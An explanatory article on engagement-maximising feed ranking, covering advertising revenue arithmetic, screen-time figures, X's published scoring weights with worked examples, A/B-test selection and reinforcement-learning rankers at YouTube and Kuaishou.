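# Engagement-maximising feed ranking, screen time and dependency

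## Why do feeds compete for people's time?

A feed is the scrolling list of posts, pictures or videos that an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube shows a user. The simplest kind is chronological and shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Most large feeds now rely on a recommender system, software that predicts how a user will respond to each of many candidate items and uses the predictions to choose and order what the user sees. This process is called feed ranking. The system mostly predicts engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as watching, liking, commenting, sharing and returning, and a formula combines the predictions for each item into a single score.

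Companies that sell advertising earn money from users who keep watching and coming back. Many parents, regulators and users therefore suspect that ranking for engagement keeps people on their phones longer than they would choose and leaves some of them unable to stop.

### Attention as a scarce good

The economic idea behind the suspicion is older than the feed. Herbert Simon, who would win the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention"; Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) gives the remark in context. Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it, because they could have spent the reading time on something else. Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018) includes an extract in which he advises friends to recalculate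 what the *New York Times* cost them, including the cost of reading it. The result usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

Simon was writing about organisations. He argued that engineers kept building systems that supplied more information, when people needed systems that held most of it back. A ranked feed does this by showing a user a few dozen posts from an enormous stock. But Simon's filter was meant to save its user's attention, while the company that runs a feed sells part of that attention to advertisers and so has a reason to want more of it. In the 1990s, people began using the phrase "attention economy" for the wider arrangement in which companies compete for and trade in people's limited time.

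### What a minute is worth

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, publishes enough figures to show how the trade works. In the second quarter of 2026 advertising brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue, as Meta (2026) reported, or nearly 98 per cent. The share was the same in the third quarter, on the figures in EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). Advertising revenue of this kind splits into four factors:

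advertising revenue = users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

Advertising revenue is, by definition, the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price per ad. The number of ads shown, which Meta calls impressions, is the number of users multiplied by the minutes each spends and the ads shown per minute. In the second quarter, Meta's impressions rose 14 per cent on the year before and its average price per ad rose 12 per cent. Together, these increases imply advertising revenue growth of about 28 per cent (1.14 × 1.12 ≈ 1.28). Meta reported 27 per cent, and the difference is due to rounding.

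If users spend 5 per cent more minutes and the other three factors stay the same, revenue also rises by 5 per cent. On Meta's second-quarter figure, that is 0.05 × $59.4 billion, or about $3 billion a quarter and nearly $12 billion a year, which few companies could ignore. About 3.6 billion people used at least one Meta app on an average day in June 2026, so advertising revenue was roughly $16.50 per person over the quarter, or 18 cents a day. The extra scrolling, which no user would notice, would add less than one cent to that daily figure.

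In practice, the other factors would change too. More minutes mean more ad slots, and more slots can lower the price of each. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that growth in impressions, especially in places where ads sell for less, had limited the rise in price. If 5 per cent more minutes lowered the price per ad by 2 per cent, revenue would still rise by 2.9 per cent (1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029), or $1.7 billion a quarter.

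A 5 per cent rise is ordinary for such changes. According to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025), time on Facebook rose 5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta credited its recommendation systems. On the 2026 call, Li reported a double-digit yearly rise in time on Instagram, "largely driven" by better recommendations, and a 9 per cent rise in time on Facebook video. She also stated the incentive plainly, saying that the two main things that move Meta's revenue are how engaging its products are and how well it makes money from that engagement.

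It is weaker evidence about what ranking does. Time on an app can grow for many reasons, and an executive explaining heavy spending on ranking to shareholders has an incentive to credit ranking. Companies separate the reasons with internal A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a different version of the product while everyone else keeps the old one. Because users are assigned at random, a later difference between large groups must come from the change. The differences are usually small. Li described one release for Reels, Instagram's short videos, as the largest single ranking improvement there to date, and said it increased Instagram sessions by 0.15 per cent. To the extent that ranking produces yearly gains of 5 or 10 per cent, those gains would have to come from many such changes.

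### Ads as the price of a free feed

A company could also earn more from the time users already spend by showing them more ads per minute. How many it can show depends on how much users mind ads. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) measured this without Facebook's help. The researchers recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed an extension in their desktop browser. For six weeks the extension only recorded what they saw and did. It then began hiding nearly all ads for a randomly chosen group, while a comparison group continued to see an unaltered feed.

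Before the change, about one item in eight was an ad. Hiding ads cut that share by 82 per cent, and over the next six weeks users spent 6 per cent more time on Facebook. Economists express this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing divided by the percentage change in another. Here the elasticity is 6 divided by −82, or about −0.07, which is very low and means that users barely reacted to seeing far fewer ads. Hiding ads also did not clearly change how long they spent on X, Reddit or YouTube.

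The 6 per cent figure is shaky on its own. It comes from comparing 413 people with hidden ads and 414 without, amounts to 0.65 minutes a day, and is not statistically distinguishable from zero in the researchers' preregistered analysis. Two further analyses, which limited the influence of a few very heavy users, showed a clear increase, and one of them put the elasticity at −0.16. The extension also did not record what people did on their phones. A much larger study addresses most of these weaknesses. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose results Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite, followed a random 0.5 per cent of all Facebook users, for whom the company had switched off ads for nine years, on both phones and computers. They found an elasticity of 0.094 in absolute value. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the time people spend on Facebook depends little on the number of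 ads.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues treat the attention users give to ads as a price. If a feed adds 15 seconds of ads to every 100 seconds of posts, 20 minutes of posts takes 23 minutes to view. Facebook users spent slightly more time on posts when the ads were removed, whereas a shopper might buy a good deal more after a similar discount. So either the ads felt like a small demand on their attention, or they had little effect on how long users stayed.

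The company can therefore show more ads without losing much of users' time. With an elasticity of −0.07, raising the number of ads per post by a tenth would reduce the time users spend by 0.7 per cent and, at an unchanged price per ad, increase revenue by about 9 per cent. In the researchers' model, two things limit how many ads a platform shows. Additional ads can lower what advertisers will pay for each, and a user who leaves makes the platform less valuable to friends who remain. The model also predicts that a platform will show fewer ads to people who mind them more, and the data fit this prediction. Two thirds of the variation in the share of ads in Facebook feeds was between users rather than between days for the same user, and people whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to ads had a share nearly two percentage points lower.

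In a part of the experiment more relevant to feeds, the extension left the number of ads unchanged for another randomly chosen group but replaced each ad with one that Facebook had picked for somebody else. This had no clear effect on time spent on Facebook over six weeks, but over nineteen weeks that time fell by 13 per cent compared with a group whose ads were still targeted. Targeting the ads therefore affected how long people stayed more than removing most of them did. The researchers did not change the order of ordinary posts, so the experiment did not test feed ranking, but the result suggests that a company seeking more of people's time would gain very little from cutting ads and might gain more from choosing what each person sees.

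The researchers conclude that the success of the advertising model does not appear to reflect exploitation of consumers. Users dislike paying money far more than they dislike ads. In simulations, only about 17 per cent chose a paid version without ads, and advertising left users better off than a subscription would. The conclusion depends on the quality of the content staying the same, which is an important condition because critics of engagement-based ranking object that advertising changes what the feed shows. The low elasticity may arise because ads barely bother people, or because people open the app out of habit without considering the ads. Hiding ads and measuring time spent cannot distinguish between these explanations.

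### How much time people spend

Time on platform means the minutes of use that the platform or device logs, rather than users' own estimates. Published figures vary a good deal, mostly because they count different things. *Online Nations report 2025* (2025), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, covers phones, tablets and computers but not television sets. Ofcom's *Media Nations 2026 UK report* (2026) includes television sets but excludes use outside the home. The research firm Ampere Analysis, whose results appeared in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), counts overlapping use in full, so an hour of scrolling while watching television counts as two hours of media. The technology news site DIGIT reported Ofcom's figures for children aged 8 to 14.

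| Who and what | Service | Minutes a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK adults, without TV sets, 2025 | YouTube | 51 (47 in 2024) | Ofcom |
| UK, at home, with TV sets, 2025 | YouTube | 41 | Ofcom |
| UK, at home, with TV sets, 2025 | All video-sharing platforms | 51 | Ofcom |
| UK and US, overlapping use included, 2026 | YouTube | 95 | Advanced Television |
| UK and US, overlapping use included, 2026 | Social media | 106 | Advanced Television |
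| UK children aged 8–14, without games consoles | YouTube | 48 | DIGIT |
| UK children aged 8–14, without games consoles | Snapchat | 45 | DIGIT |

Even Ofcom's own YouTube figures do not fully agree. Of the 41 minutes at home, 19 were on a television set, which leaves 22 on other devices, yet another Ofcom figure puts use of those devices in any location at 51 minutes. Use outside the home must explain part of the gap, and differences in method probably explain more. The average British user probably spends between 40 minutes and an hour and a half a day on YouTube, but the direction of change is more reliable than the level. YouTube viewing at home on television sets more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, from 9 minutes a day.

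UK adults spend about four and a half hours a day online, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025), and half of that time goes to services owned by Meta or Alphabet, the parent company of YouTube and Google. The total includes search, maps and messages as well as feeds.

Minutes are also a rough measure of attention. A third of YouTube users told Ampere they put it on when they want something in the background. And long use can be welcome. DIGIT reported that 91 per cent of British children aged 8 to 17 say they are happy with what they do online. But between 15 and 24 per cent of the time 8- to 14-year-olds spend on the four main services they use is between nine in the evening and five in the morning.

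### From incentive to dependency

Heavy use is different from trouble with use, which comes in degrees that people often lump together as "addiction". A habit is behaviour that a cue triggers with little deliberation, whether or not it is harmful. Someone who opens Instagram whenever the bus is late has a habit. If she has decided to give it up but still keeps opening it week after week, her use is compulsive, because it continues although she wants to stop or cut down. Dependency goes further. A person with dependency reports both having lost control over use and suffering distress or harm to daily life, such as lost sleep or neglected work. Researchers usually identify dependency by questionnaire, and it is not a medical diagnosis.

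The charge against engagement-based ranking is that it leads from the revenue equation all the way to this last condition. Spelled out, the charge is a causal chain:

business incentive → ranking objective → more time on the platform → dependency

Each causal link needs its own evidence, because each could fail while the others hold. Advertising gives companies a motive to increase the time people spend on their feeds, but their engineers may not design the ranking system to do that. A company might accept shorter visits today if they made users more likely to be around next year, and we can learn which it chose only from the systems themselves or documents about them. A ranking objective that favours engagement might not lengthen use by much, since work and sleep limit people's time. The best evidence on this is an A/B test that changes the ranking and records the minutes people spend.

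The step from time to dependency is the hardest to test. People who report losing control tend to use these apps a lot, but loneliness or poor sleep could cause both the heavy use and the distress. To show that ranking is the cause, researchers would have to change it for randomly chosen people, wait, and then ask about control and harm as well as measure time spent. Measuring time alone could miss the effect, because a feed that people check thirty times a day for a minute each might be harder to stop using than one they watch for an hour every evening.

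## How does a feed decide what to show next?

A company's motive to sell more minutes can affect users only through the software that picks their posts. X, formerly Twitter, has published more of that software than any other large social network, so its default feed, For You, is the easiest to follow from start to finish. Other large feeds go through much the same steps. The software gathers candidate posts, uses models to make predictions about them, scores them and applies some rules. It then records what the user does, and engineers use the record to retrain the models.

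### Gathering the candidates

When someone opens the app, X's software looks up whom they follow and what they recently liked, answered or shared. It then collects candidate posts from two main sources, which X (2026) describes in notes accompanying the code. One is a store of recent posts from followed accounts. The other is a search through everyone else's posts. For this search, one model turns the user's history into a long list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software measures similarity by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, then keeps the posts with the highest totals. This comparison is rough but fast enough to run on millions of posts, and it leaves far fewer for a slower, better model to score.

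Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, put the pool of candidate posts at roughly 1,500 in the 2023 version of the system, about half of them from followed accounts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found about 1,700 in the 2025 version. A post outside the pool cannot appear however well it would score, so the choice of sources shapes the feed before ranking begins. According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), 39 per cent of Facebook feed views in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 came from recommended posts by sources the viewer had no connection to, none of which a chronological feed would have shown.

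X's software then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts older than a set limit, and any post that comes from a blocked account or contains a word the user has muted.

### From predictions to a score

For each remaining post, the ranking model estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, open the author's profile and so on. X's notes of May 2026 list fifteen of these behaviours, four of which signal dislike: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

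The model learns from a log of earlier showings. Each entry records the data the software had about the user and the post, and what the user then did. Training adjusts the model until its estimates fit the log, so that about one in ten of the showings it gives a 0.10 chance of a like ended in one. For viewing time, the model predicts a number of seconds instead of a probability.

These predictions are forecasts, and engineers can check them against what users do. How much each behaviour should count is another matter. Li and Gao describe it as a judgement made by the platform. The judgement sits in the scoring formula:

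score = sum of (weight × predicted probability or predicted seconds)

Suppose the software has two posts left to rank. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, with a 0.10 chance of a like, a 0.02 chance of a comment and 8 expected seconds of viewing. Post B is a video of a man restoring a rusty axe, with a 0.05 chance of a like, a 0.01 chance of a comment and 30 expected seconds of viewing. The company weights a like at 1, a comment at 5 and each second of viewing at 0.01.

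A: (1 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.02) + (0.01 × 8) = 0.28

B: (1 × 0.05) + (5 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 30) = 0.40

The axe post (B) ranks first, although the user is only half as likely to like it or comment on it. If the company sets the weight on seconds to zero, the photo ranks first, scoring 0.20 to B's 0.10. The order flips at a weight of about 0.0045 per second, where B's 22 extra seconds make up for its shortfall of 0.10 on likes and comments. An engineer can therefore reverse the order by editing that one weight, without changing the model or what it has learned about the user.

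Because the formula is a sum, a lot of one behaviour can make up for a lack of another. With these weights, 100 seconds of viewing count as much as a like that is certain to happen, so a video that hardly anyone would like or share can rank first in a feed if people watch it for long enough. Li and Gao call this property "engagement fungibility" and blame it for some of the spread of misinformation on X. Among tweets from the 2024 American election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of the engagement with posts from low-credibility sources and 46 per cent of the engagement with posts from high-credibility ones. A sum lets quick likes and reposts make up for the smaller share of replies.

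### Rules, records and retraining

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of the code that X published in August 2026, lists several adjustments made after the sum. One stops a single author from filling the feed. The author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent and the third about 44 per cent, with a floor of 25 per cent. If the axe restorer had a second video that also scored 0.40, its score would fall to 0.25 and the holiday photo would rank between the two videos. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score, which would leave the first axe video at 0.30, still just ahead of the photo. A later step spreads out posts that resemble each other.

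X also runs a safety check after ranking. The software selects 50 posts and shows 35, using the spares to replace any that the check removes. The check is stricter for recommended posts than for posts by followed accounts, so a post that looks like spam may reach only its author's followers. All these rules trim and reshuffle a list that the scoring formula has already ordered, so the formula's weights still have most of the influence over what comes first.

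The app logs which posts appeared on the screen, how long each stayed there and what the user tapped. This log supplies training examples for the next version of the models. Meta says in *Facebook Feed AI system*, an explanatory page for users, that its models and the signals they use change frequently.

Retraining creates a loop, because the log contains responses only to posts the feed showed. A user who watches three axe videos to the end adds three long viewing times to the log. The next model predicts longer viewing times for axe videos, so the feed shows more of them and the log gains more responses to them. The same user might have liked gardening videos more, but the system has no record of that. X's software partly counters this by occasionally lifting a post from a little-known author to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, where it can collect some responses. Companies also choose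 which responses to record. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X counts a negative reaction for ranking only when the post reached the person in the home feed. People who share a link in a group chat and report the post together should therefore have little effect.

### What companies have chosen to count

Until 2012 YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click. A click counted even if the viewer gave up after five seconds, so misleading titles and thumbnails did well. In 2012 the company started using watch time instead. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who led its recommendations work, wrote in 2021 that views immediately dropped by a fifth, and that YouTube accepted the loss because it thought watch time was a better sign of what viewers valued.

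In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from internal documents, how the feed scored these interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty, with multipliers for how close the two people were. Some Facebook staff thought the change had favoured posts that start arguments, because arguments produce a lot of comments.

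The *New York Times* reported TikTok's version the same year, from an internal document for employees. Its simplified formula used four predictions: the chance of a like, the chance of a comment, the playing time and the chance that the user plays the video at all. The formula multiplied each prediction by a value that the document did not specify.

X gives the most detail about how it ranks posts. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Time counted mainly indirectly. PostEverywhere lists a weight of 10 for opening a conversation and staying at least two minutes, and 0.005 for watching half of a video. The full table in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) shows that by August 2026 the weight on a reply had fallen to 5, copying a post's link had a weight of 20, and each predicted second of viewing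 had a weight of 0.004.

The two example posts score differently under these formulas. The table simplifies all four formulas by using only the weights for likes, comments and viewing time and treating every comment as substantial. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Formula | Like | Comment | Each second | Photo (A) | Axe video (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time alone, as a rough stand-in for YouTube in 2012 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | **30** |
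| Facebook, 2018 | 1 | 30 | 0 | **0.70** | 0.35 |
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0 | **0.32** | 0.16 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.004 | 0.182 | **0.195** |

In the last row, the video narrowly outscores the photo, and viewing time supplies 0.12 of the video's 0.195. Viewing time adds this much despite a weight of only 0.004, compared with 20 for copying a link, because it often runs to tens of seconds, while the chance that a given user copies a given link may be one in several thousand. What a behaviour adds to the score depends on both its weight and the usual size of the prediction, so the weights alone reveal little about what drives a feed. The video's win assumes that X puts plain seconds into the formula. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that the software may rescale them first. The photo could then win.

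People also misread the large negative weights. X gives a report a weight of −234, and after the release people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov writes that X's engineers added a note the next day to correct them. The weight is multiplied by the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. For a viewer with a 0.10 chance of liking a post and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the post's score and the report subtracts 0.023.

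People who post adapt to whatever a ranking formula counts. Misleading thumbnails drew clicks on YouTube, quarrels drew comments on Facebook, and some people on X now write posts that fish for replies. X has responded with labels for such posts. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from December 2026, a user named Mick quotes X's description of the label. According to that description, predicted replies to a labelled post stop counting towards its rank. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live because one switch is missing from the public code.

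The weights also keep changing. Only the ratios between them affect the order of posts, and the penalty on a predicted "not interested" had fallen from about 86 times the weight on a like in August to about 79 times that weight. Mick found that the penalty had risen from 43.2 to 55.72 and presents this as the penalty growing harsher, but the weight on a like rose proportionally more over the same months, from 0.5 to 0.708.

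### What companies disclose now

X published code in January 2026 without the weights, and researchers complained that it did little to help them understand how the feed works, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X released the weights in August, in an update that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Bekavac and Mayer audited an older collection of X's code, last updated in 2025, and found thirty ranking weights, all set to zero as placeholders. They also note that with any such release, outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs.

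No other large network has disclosed as much. Meta describes how Facebook gathers and ranks posts in four steps and lists the kinds of predictions and signals that matter most, but it gives no weights. It began publishing this material in 2023 with *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*. The Verge Today quotes Meta's 2023 page on Instagram's feed, where the predictions include how likely a user is to spend more than 15 seconds in the session and how long they will look at the next two posts. YouTube and TikTok also name viewing time among their signals but don't say how much it counts. European law requires little more public disclosure, since platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language.

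Large feeds are known to use viewing time, but outsiders know its weight only at X. The example shows that this weight can decide the order of the feed.

### Deliberate and passive signals

Some of the behaviour in the log is deliberate feedback to the company, such as following an account, answering a survey about the feed or tapping "not interested". Viewing time is passive, because the app records it whether or not the user means to give feedback. A like falls somewhere between, since people often like a post to please a friend.

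Passive signals are far more plentiful than active ones. Every post on the screen produces a viewing time, even if it is half a second, while most people rarely answer surveys and only occasionally follow new accounts. Users also have little control over passive signals. People can linger on a post without wanting to see more like it, so a feed that records only viewing time cannot separate the posts they want from those that merely catch their attention.

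Users have to correct the feed deliberately, and the companies let these corrections have some effect on ranking. Tapping "show less" on Facebook temporarily lowers the score of that post and similar ones, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Twitter's 2023 formula gave "not interested" a heavy negative weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes this as welcome because it let users improve their feeds by spending a little time teaching the system what they did not want.

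Under the August 2026 weights, the axe video led the holiday photo by 0.013. With a penalty of 43.2, raising the predicted chance of a "not interested" tap by 0.0003, or three taps in ten thousand showings, would wipe out that lead. A deliberate signal can therefore easily outweigh half a minute of viewing, but only if the model predicts it. If someone watches axe videos until one in the morning, regrets it and never taps "not interested", the model receives a long viewing time and no sign of regret.

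### Selection by A/B test

What a feed shows also depends on how the company chooses changes to its software. Engineers constantly propose changes, such as a new source of candidate posts, a better model of comments or a gentler rule on repeated authors. The company A/B tests each one and launches those that do well. If it measures success by engagement or minutes spent, the feed can drift towards longer use even when none of its models has time as a target.

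Suppose a company ranks its feed by likes and comments alone. One team proposes drawing more candidates from long videos, and another proposes replacing long videos with short text posts. Neither proposal changes the ranking formula. In tests, the first slightly raises time on the platform and the second lowers it, so the company launches the first and drops the second. After a few hundred such decisions, the feed is largely the result of changes the company kept because they made people stay longer, even though the ranking formula doesn't include time spent.

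Many small changes can together produce a much larger increase in use. Suppose 200 changes are proposed in a year, and their true effects on time spent are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 per cent. About half of them would lengthen use, by 0.04 per cent on average. Launching only those hundred would add about 4 per cent to time on the platform in a year, if the effects add up. The largest of the 200 effects would probably be about 0.14 per cent, close to the 0.15 per cent gain in sessions from Meta's best Reels release. In practice the total would be lower, because noisy test results make some changes look better than they are, and because two changes may capture the same extra minutes.

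The direction of the drift depends on how a company measures success, and the evidence on this is patchy but fairly consistent. YouTube set a goal in 2012 of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in 2016. The TikTok document from 2021 listed retention (whether users come back) and time spent as the two measures the company pursued to add daily users. At Facebook, according to a 2020 memo quoted by the *Wall Street Journal*, Zuckerberg would not extend a change meant to reduce harmful content if it substantially reduced the "meaningful social interactions" measure. That measure counted comments and reshares rather than minutes, so Facebook was not simply trying to increase time spent with its launches in those years. A company that judged its tests by asking users whether they were glad they had visited would select a different feed through the same process.

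X's public code shows that the company runs experiments, but not how it judges them. Bekavac and Mayer found that ranking settings can differ between experiment groups. The August release includes code to withhold a fixed share of posts from particular viewers so that engineers can measure the difference, although X had set the share to zero. X has not disclosed which changes it tested and rejected, or why.

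The length of a test also matters. A two-week test measures the extra minutes a change brings in during those two weeks. It misses users who slowly tire of the feed and leave months later, unless the company keeps some users on the old version long enough to compare how many leave each version.

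## What does reinforcement learning change in feed ranking?

The scoring formulas described so far rank a post by the response it is likely to get and leave out what the user does afterwards. A video that holds someone for 30 seconds but prompts them to leave the app can outrank one that holds them for 20 seconds but leads to an hour of viewing. Reinforcement learning trains software on the total result of a sequence of choices. Several companies use it to account for later viewing or visits when ranking posts.

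### The sum a feed can maximise

Engineers define the problem with five terms. The state is the information the system has about the user at a given moment, such as recent viewing, location and time of day. An action is what the system shows next, either one video or a page of them. The reward is a number the system receives after each action, such as the seconds the user watched. The policy is the learned rule that picks an action for each state. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

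Training searches for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

expected discounted reward = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

r₀ is the reward from the item shown now, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen while this policy runs the feed. With γ at 0.9, a second of viewing ten items from now counts for about a third as much as a second of viewing now, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. With γ at 0, every term after the first disappears and only the immediate response matters.

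Suppose the feed must choose between two videos. Video X will probably hold the user for 30 seconds, and people who watch it go on to watch about 20 seconds more. Video Y will hold the user for 20 seconds, with about 60 seconds of viewing to follow. If all the later viewing counts as one step ahead, the totals are:

video X: 30 + 20γ

video Y: 20 + 60γ

With a discount factor of 0, video X scores 30 and video Y scores 20, but with a factor of 0.9, Y scores 74 and X scores 48. They tie at 35 when the factor is 0.25. Changing the discount factor alone can therefore change the order, just as changing a weight in the scoring formula can.

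A user might watch for another 60 seconds after video Y because it opens a good series, or because it stops just before answering a question it raised. Both cases add the same amount to the sum, so the formula alone cannot show whether looking ahead protects users or harms them.

In practice, engineers choose the discount factor partly for technical reasons. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) discount later rewards to reduce noise in training, as they explain in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, which describes a system at YouTube. A low discount factor may therefore mean only that the engineers could not learn reliably from distant events.

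### Prediction, exploration and planning

Most of a feed's adaptation to its users comes from the supervised prediction described earlier, though people often use "reinforcement learning" for any feed that adapts. Supervised prediction learns nothing about how a user would respond to kinds of video that the feed never shows them.

Bandit algorithms fill such gaps by experiment. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines has to spend some coins to find out which pays best. If a man watches axe videos, a bandit feed occasionally shows him a gardening video, despite its lower predicted response, because his reaction will improve later predictions. But the algorithm still scores each showing only by the reward from that showing. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises bandits on this point, arguing that they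 handle exploration but neglect how one step affects the next.

Full reinforcement learning includes that effect. Showing the man the gardening video changes the state, because he may now be someone who watches gardening videos. The viewing this leads to over the following days counts towards the value of showing him the first video.

Engineers choose the algorithm and the length of the horizon separately. They can give an ordinary supervised model a long horizon by training it to predict the saves a user will make in the rest of a session, or they can use a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a reward that ends at the current item. Companies do both, so determining a feed's horizon requires knowing its reward and discount factor.

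### Learning from what earlier versions showed

A feed has to try its recommendations on real people, whereas software that learns a board game can play millions of games against itself. A bad policy drives users away, so most deployed systems learn from logs of what earlier versions showed and how users reacted.

A reinforcement learning ranker can estimate the value of each choice as the reward it brings now plus the discounted reward that follows. Suppose the log records that a user watched video Y for 20 seconds and then opened another page, which the current model values at 60. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the training target for video Y is 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 74. The next page's value is learned in the same way, using the value of the page after it, so later rewards come to affect the estimated values of earlier choices.

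The other common way, the policy gradient, adjusts the policy directly. Training raises the probability of each logged choice in proportion to the reward that followed it. This causes a problem because the log contains mostly items that the old policy tended to show. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in a small simulation with ten items, where item 1 gave a reward of 1, item 2 gave 2, and so on up to 10. The old policy favoured the worst items and showed item 1 ten times as often as item 10. A new policy trained on this log without correcting for this would show item 10 only 4.5 per cent of the time, exactly as often as item 1, because item 10 gives ten times the reward but appears in the log a tenth as often.

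Their remedy multiplies each logged example by the probability that the new policy would make that choice, divided by the probability that the old one would. Rare choices then count for more, and in the simulation the new policy learned to show item 10 every time. But this ratio can become very large for an item that the old policy almost never showed, and a single long viewing can distort the whole policy. YouTube's engineers capped the ratio at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, viewing time fell by 0.52 per cent.

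This problem grows with the number of steps a correction covers, because the steps' ratios have to be multiplied together. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of five choices in a row, the weight is already 32. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies such a product to stretches of a session, and its system, too, can train only on sessions that another policy produced.

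Ben Ayed and colleagues at Pinterest instead trained their policy on simulated users. Their simulator is the company's existing supervised model, which predicts whether a user in a given state would save a video, watch it, hide it or leave. The policy can make millions of mistakes in simulation without affecting real users. However, it can learn only as much about people's later behaviour as the supervised model already captures, and that model also learned from logs.

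### Two systems at YouTube

The policy-gradient system that Chen and colleagues describe picked candidate videos for YouTube's home page and for the panel beside a playing video. It was one of many candidate sources, and a separate model ranked their candidates. A recommended video that nobody clicked earned no reward. For clicked videos, the engineers write only that the reward reflects "different user activities". The "long term" in their work is the following 4 to 10 hours, over which they added up the reward.

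They then A/B tested a series of refinements, mainly measuring viewing time. Adding data from a small group of users who saw more random recommendations increased viewing time by 0.07 per cent. The correction for bias from the old policy did not clearly change viewing time, though people watched 0.53 per cent more videos. A further correction, which accounted for a page showing many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85 per cent but reduced the number of videos watched by 0.16 per cent. Both groups in these tests had a policy-gradient system with the same reward, so the tests measure the effect of the refinements and do not compare the system with a supervised one.

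A second YouTube experiment did isolate the effect of optimising for future engagement. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, started with the model that ranked the home page, which scored each video partly by the immediate engagement it was expected to bring. They replaced that estimate with one of engagement over the following days and kept the same network design and inputs. A video's score then depended on the chance of a click multiplied by the value of the engagement expected to follow. Because some people return within an hour and others after a week, the researchers discounted future engagement by elapsed time instead of by number of visits.

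A small share of users got the new ranking for three weeks. Their sessions had more engagement time than those of users with the old model, which YouTube had already tuned heavily for immediate engagement. This is good evidence that a longer horizon can lengthen sessions by itself. It is weaker evidence of how much, because the paper shows the size of the effect only as points on a graph. The paper also doesn't give the length of the horizon in days.

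Ie and colleagues made a cruder comparison on simulated users, with discount factors of 0 (short-sighted) and 1 (far-sighted). The best far-sighted policy collected 5 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one by recommending higher-quality items, which kept the simulated users in the session longer. The simulation could not show whether real people stay longer because the videos are better or for worse reasons.

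### Return as the reward

A company can also reward the system for bringing users back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, did this. The paper's main measure is returning time, the gap between a user's last request for videos in one session and the first request in the next. Training aims to minimise the discounted sum of these gaps. If someone closes the app at eleven at night and opens it again at seven, the gap is eight hours. If they lie awake and open it after twenty minutes, the shorter gap counts as a far better outcome in training.

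Here the discount applies between sessions. With a factor of 0.95, a gap about fourteen sessions ahead counts half as much as the next one. That is two weeks ahead for someone who opens the app once a day, and two days ahead for someone who opens it seven times a day. There is no discount within a session, because the return comes only at the end and would otherwise be discounted to almost nothing.

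Kuaishou kept the ordinary scoring formula and used reinforcement learning to choose its weights each time a user requests videos. Supervised models first predict eight responses to each candidate video, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. The learned policy then gives each prediction a weight between 0 and 4, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums.

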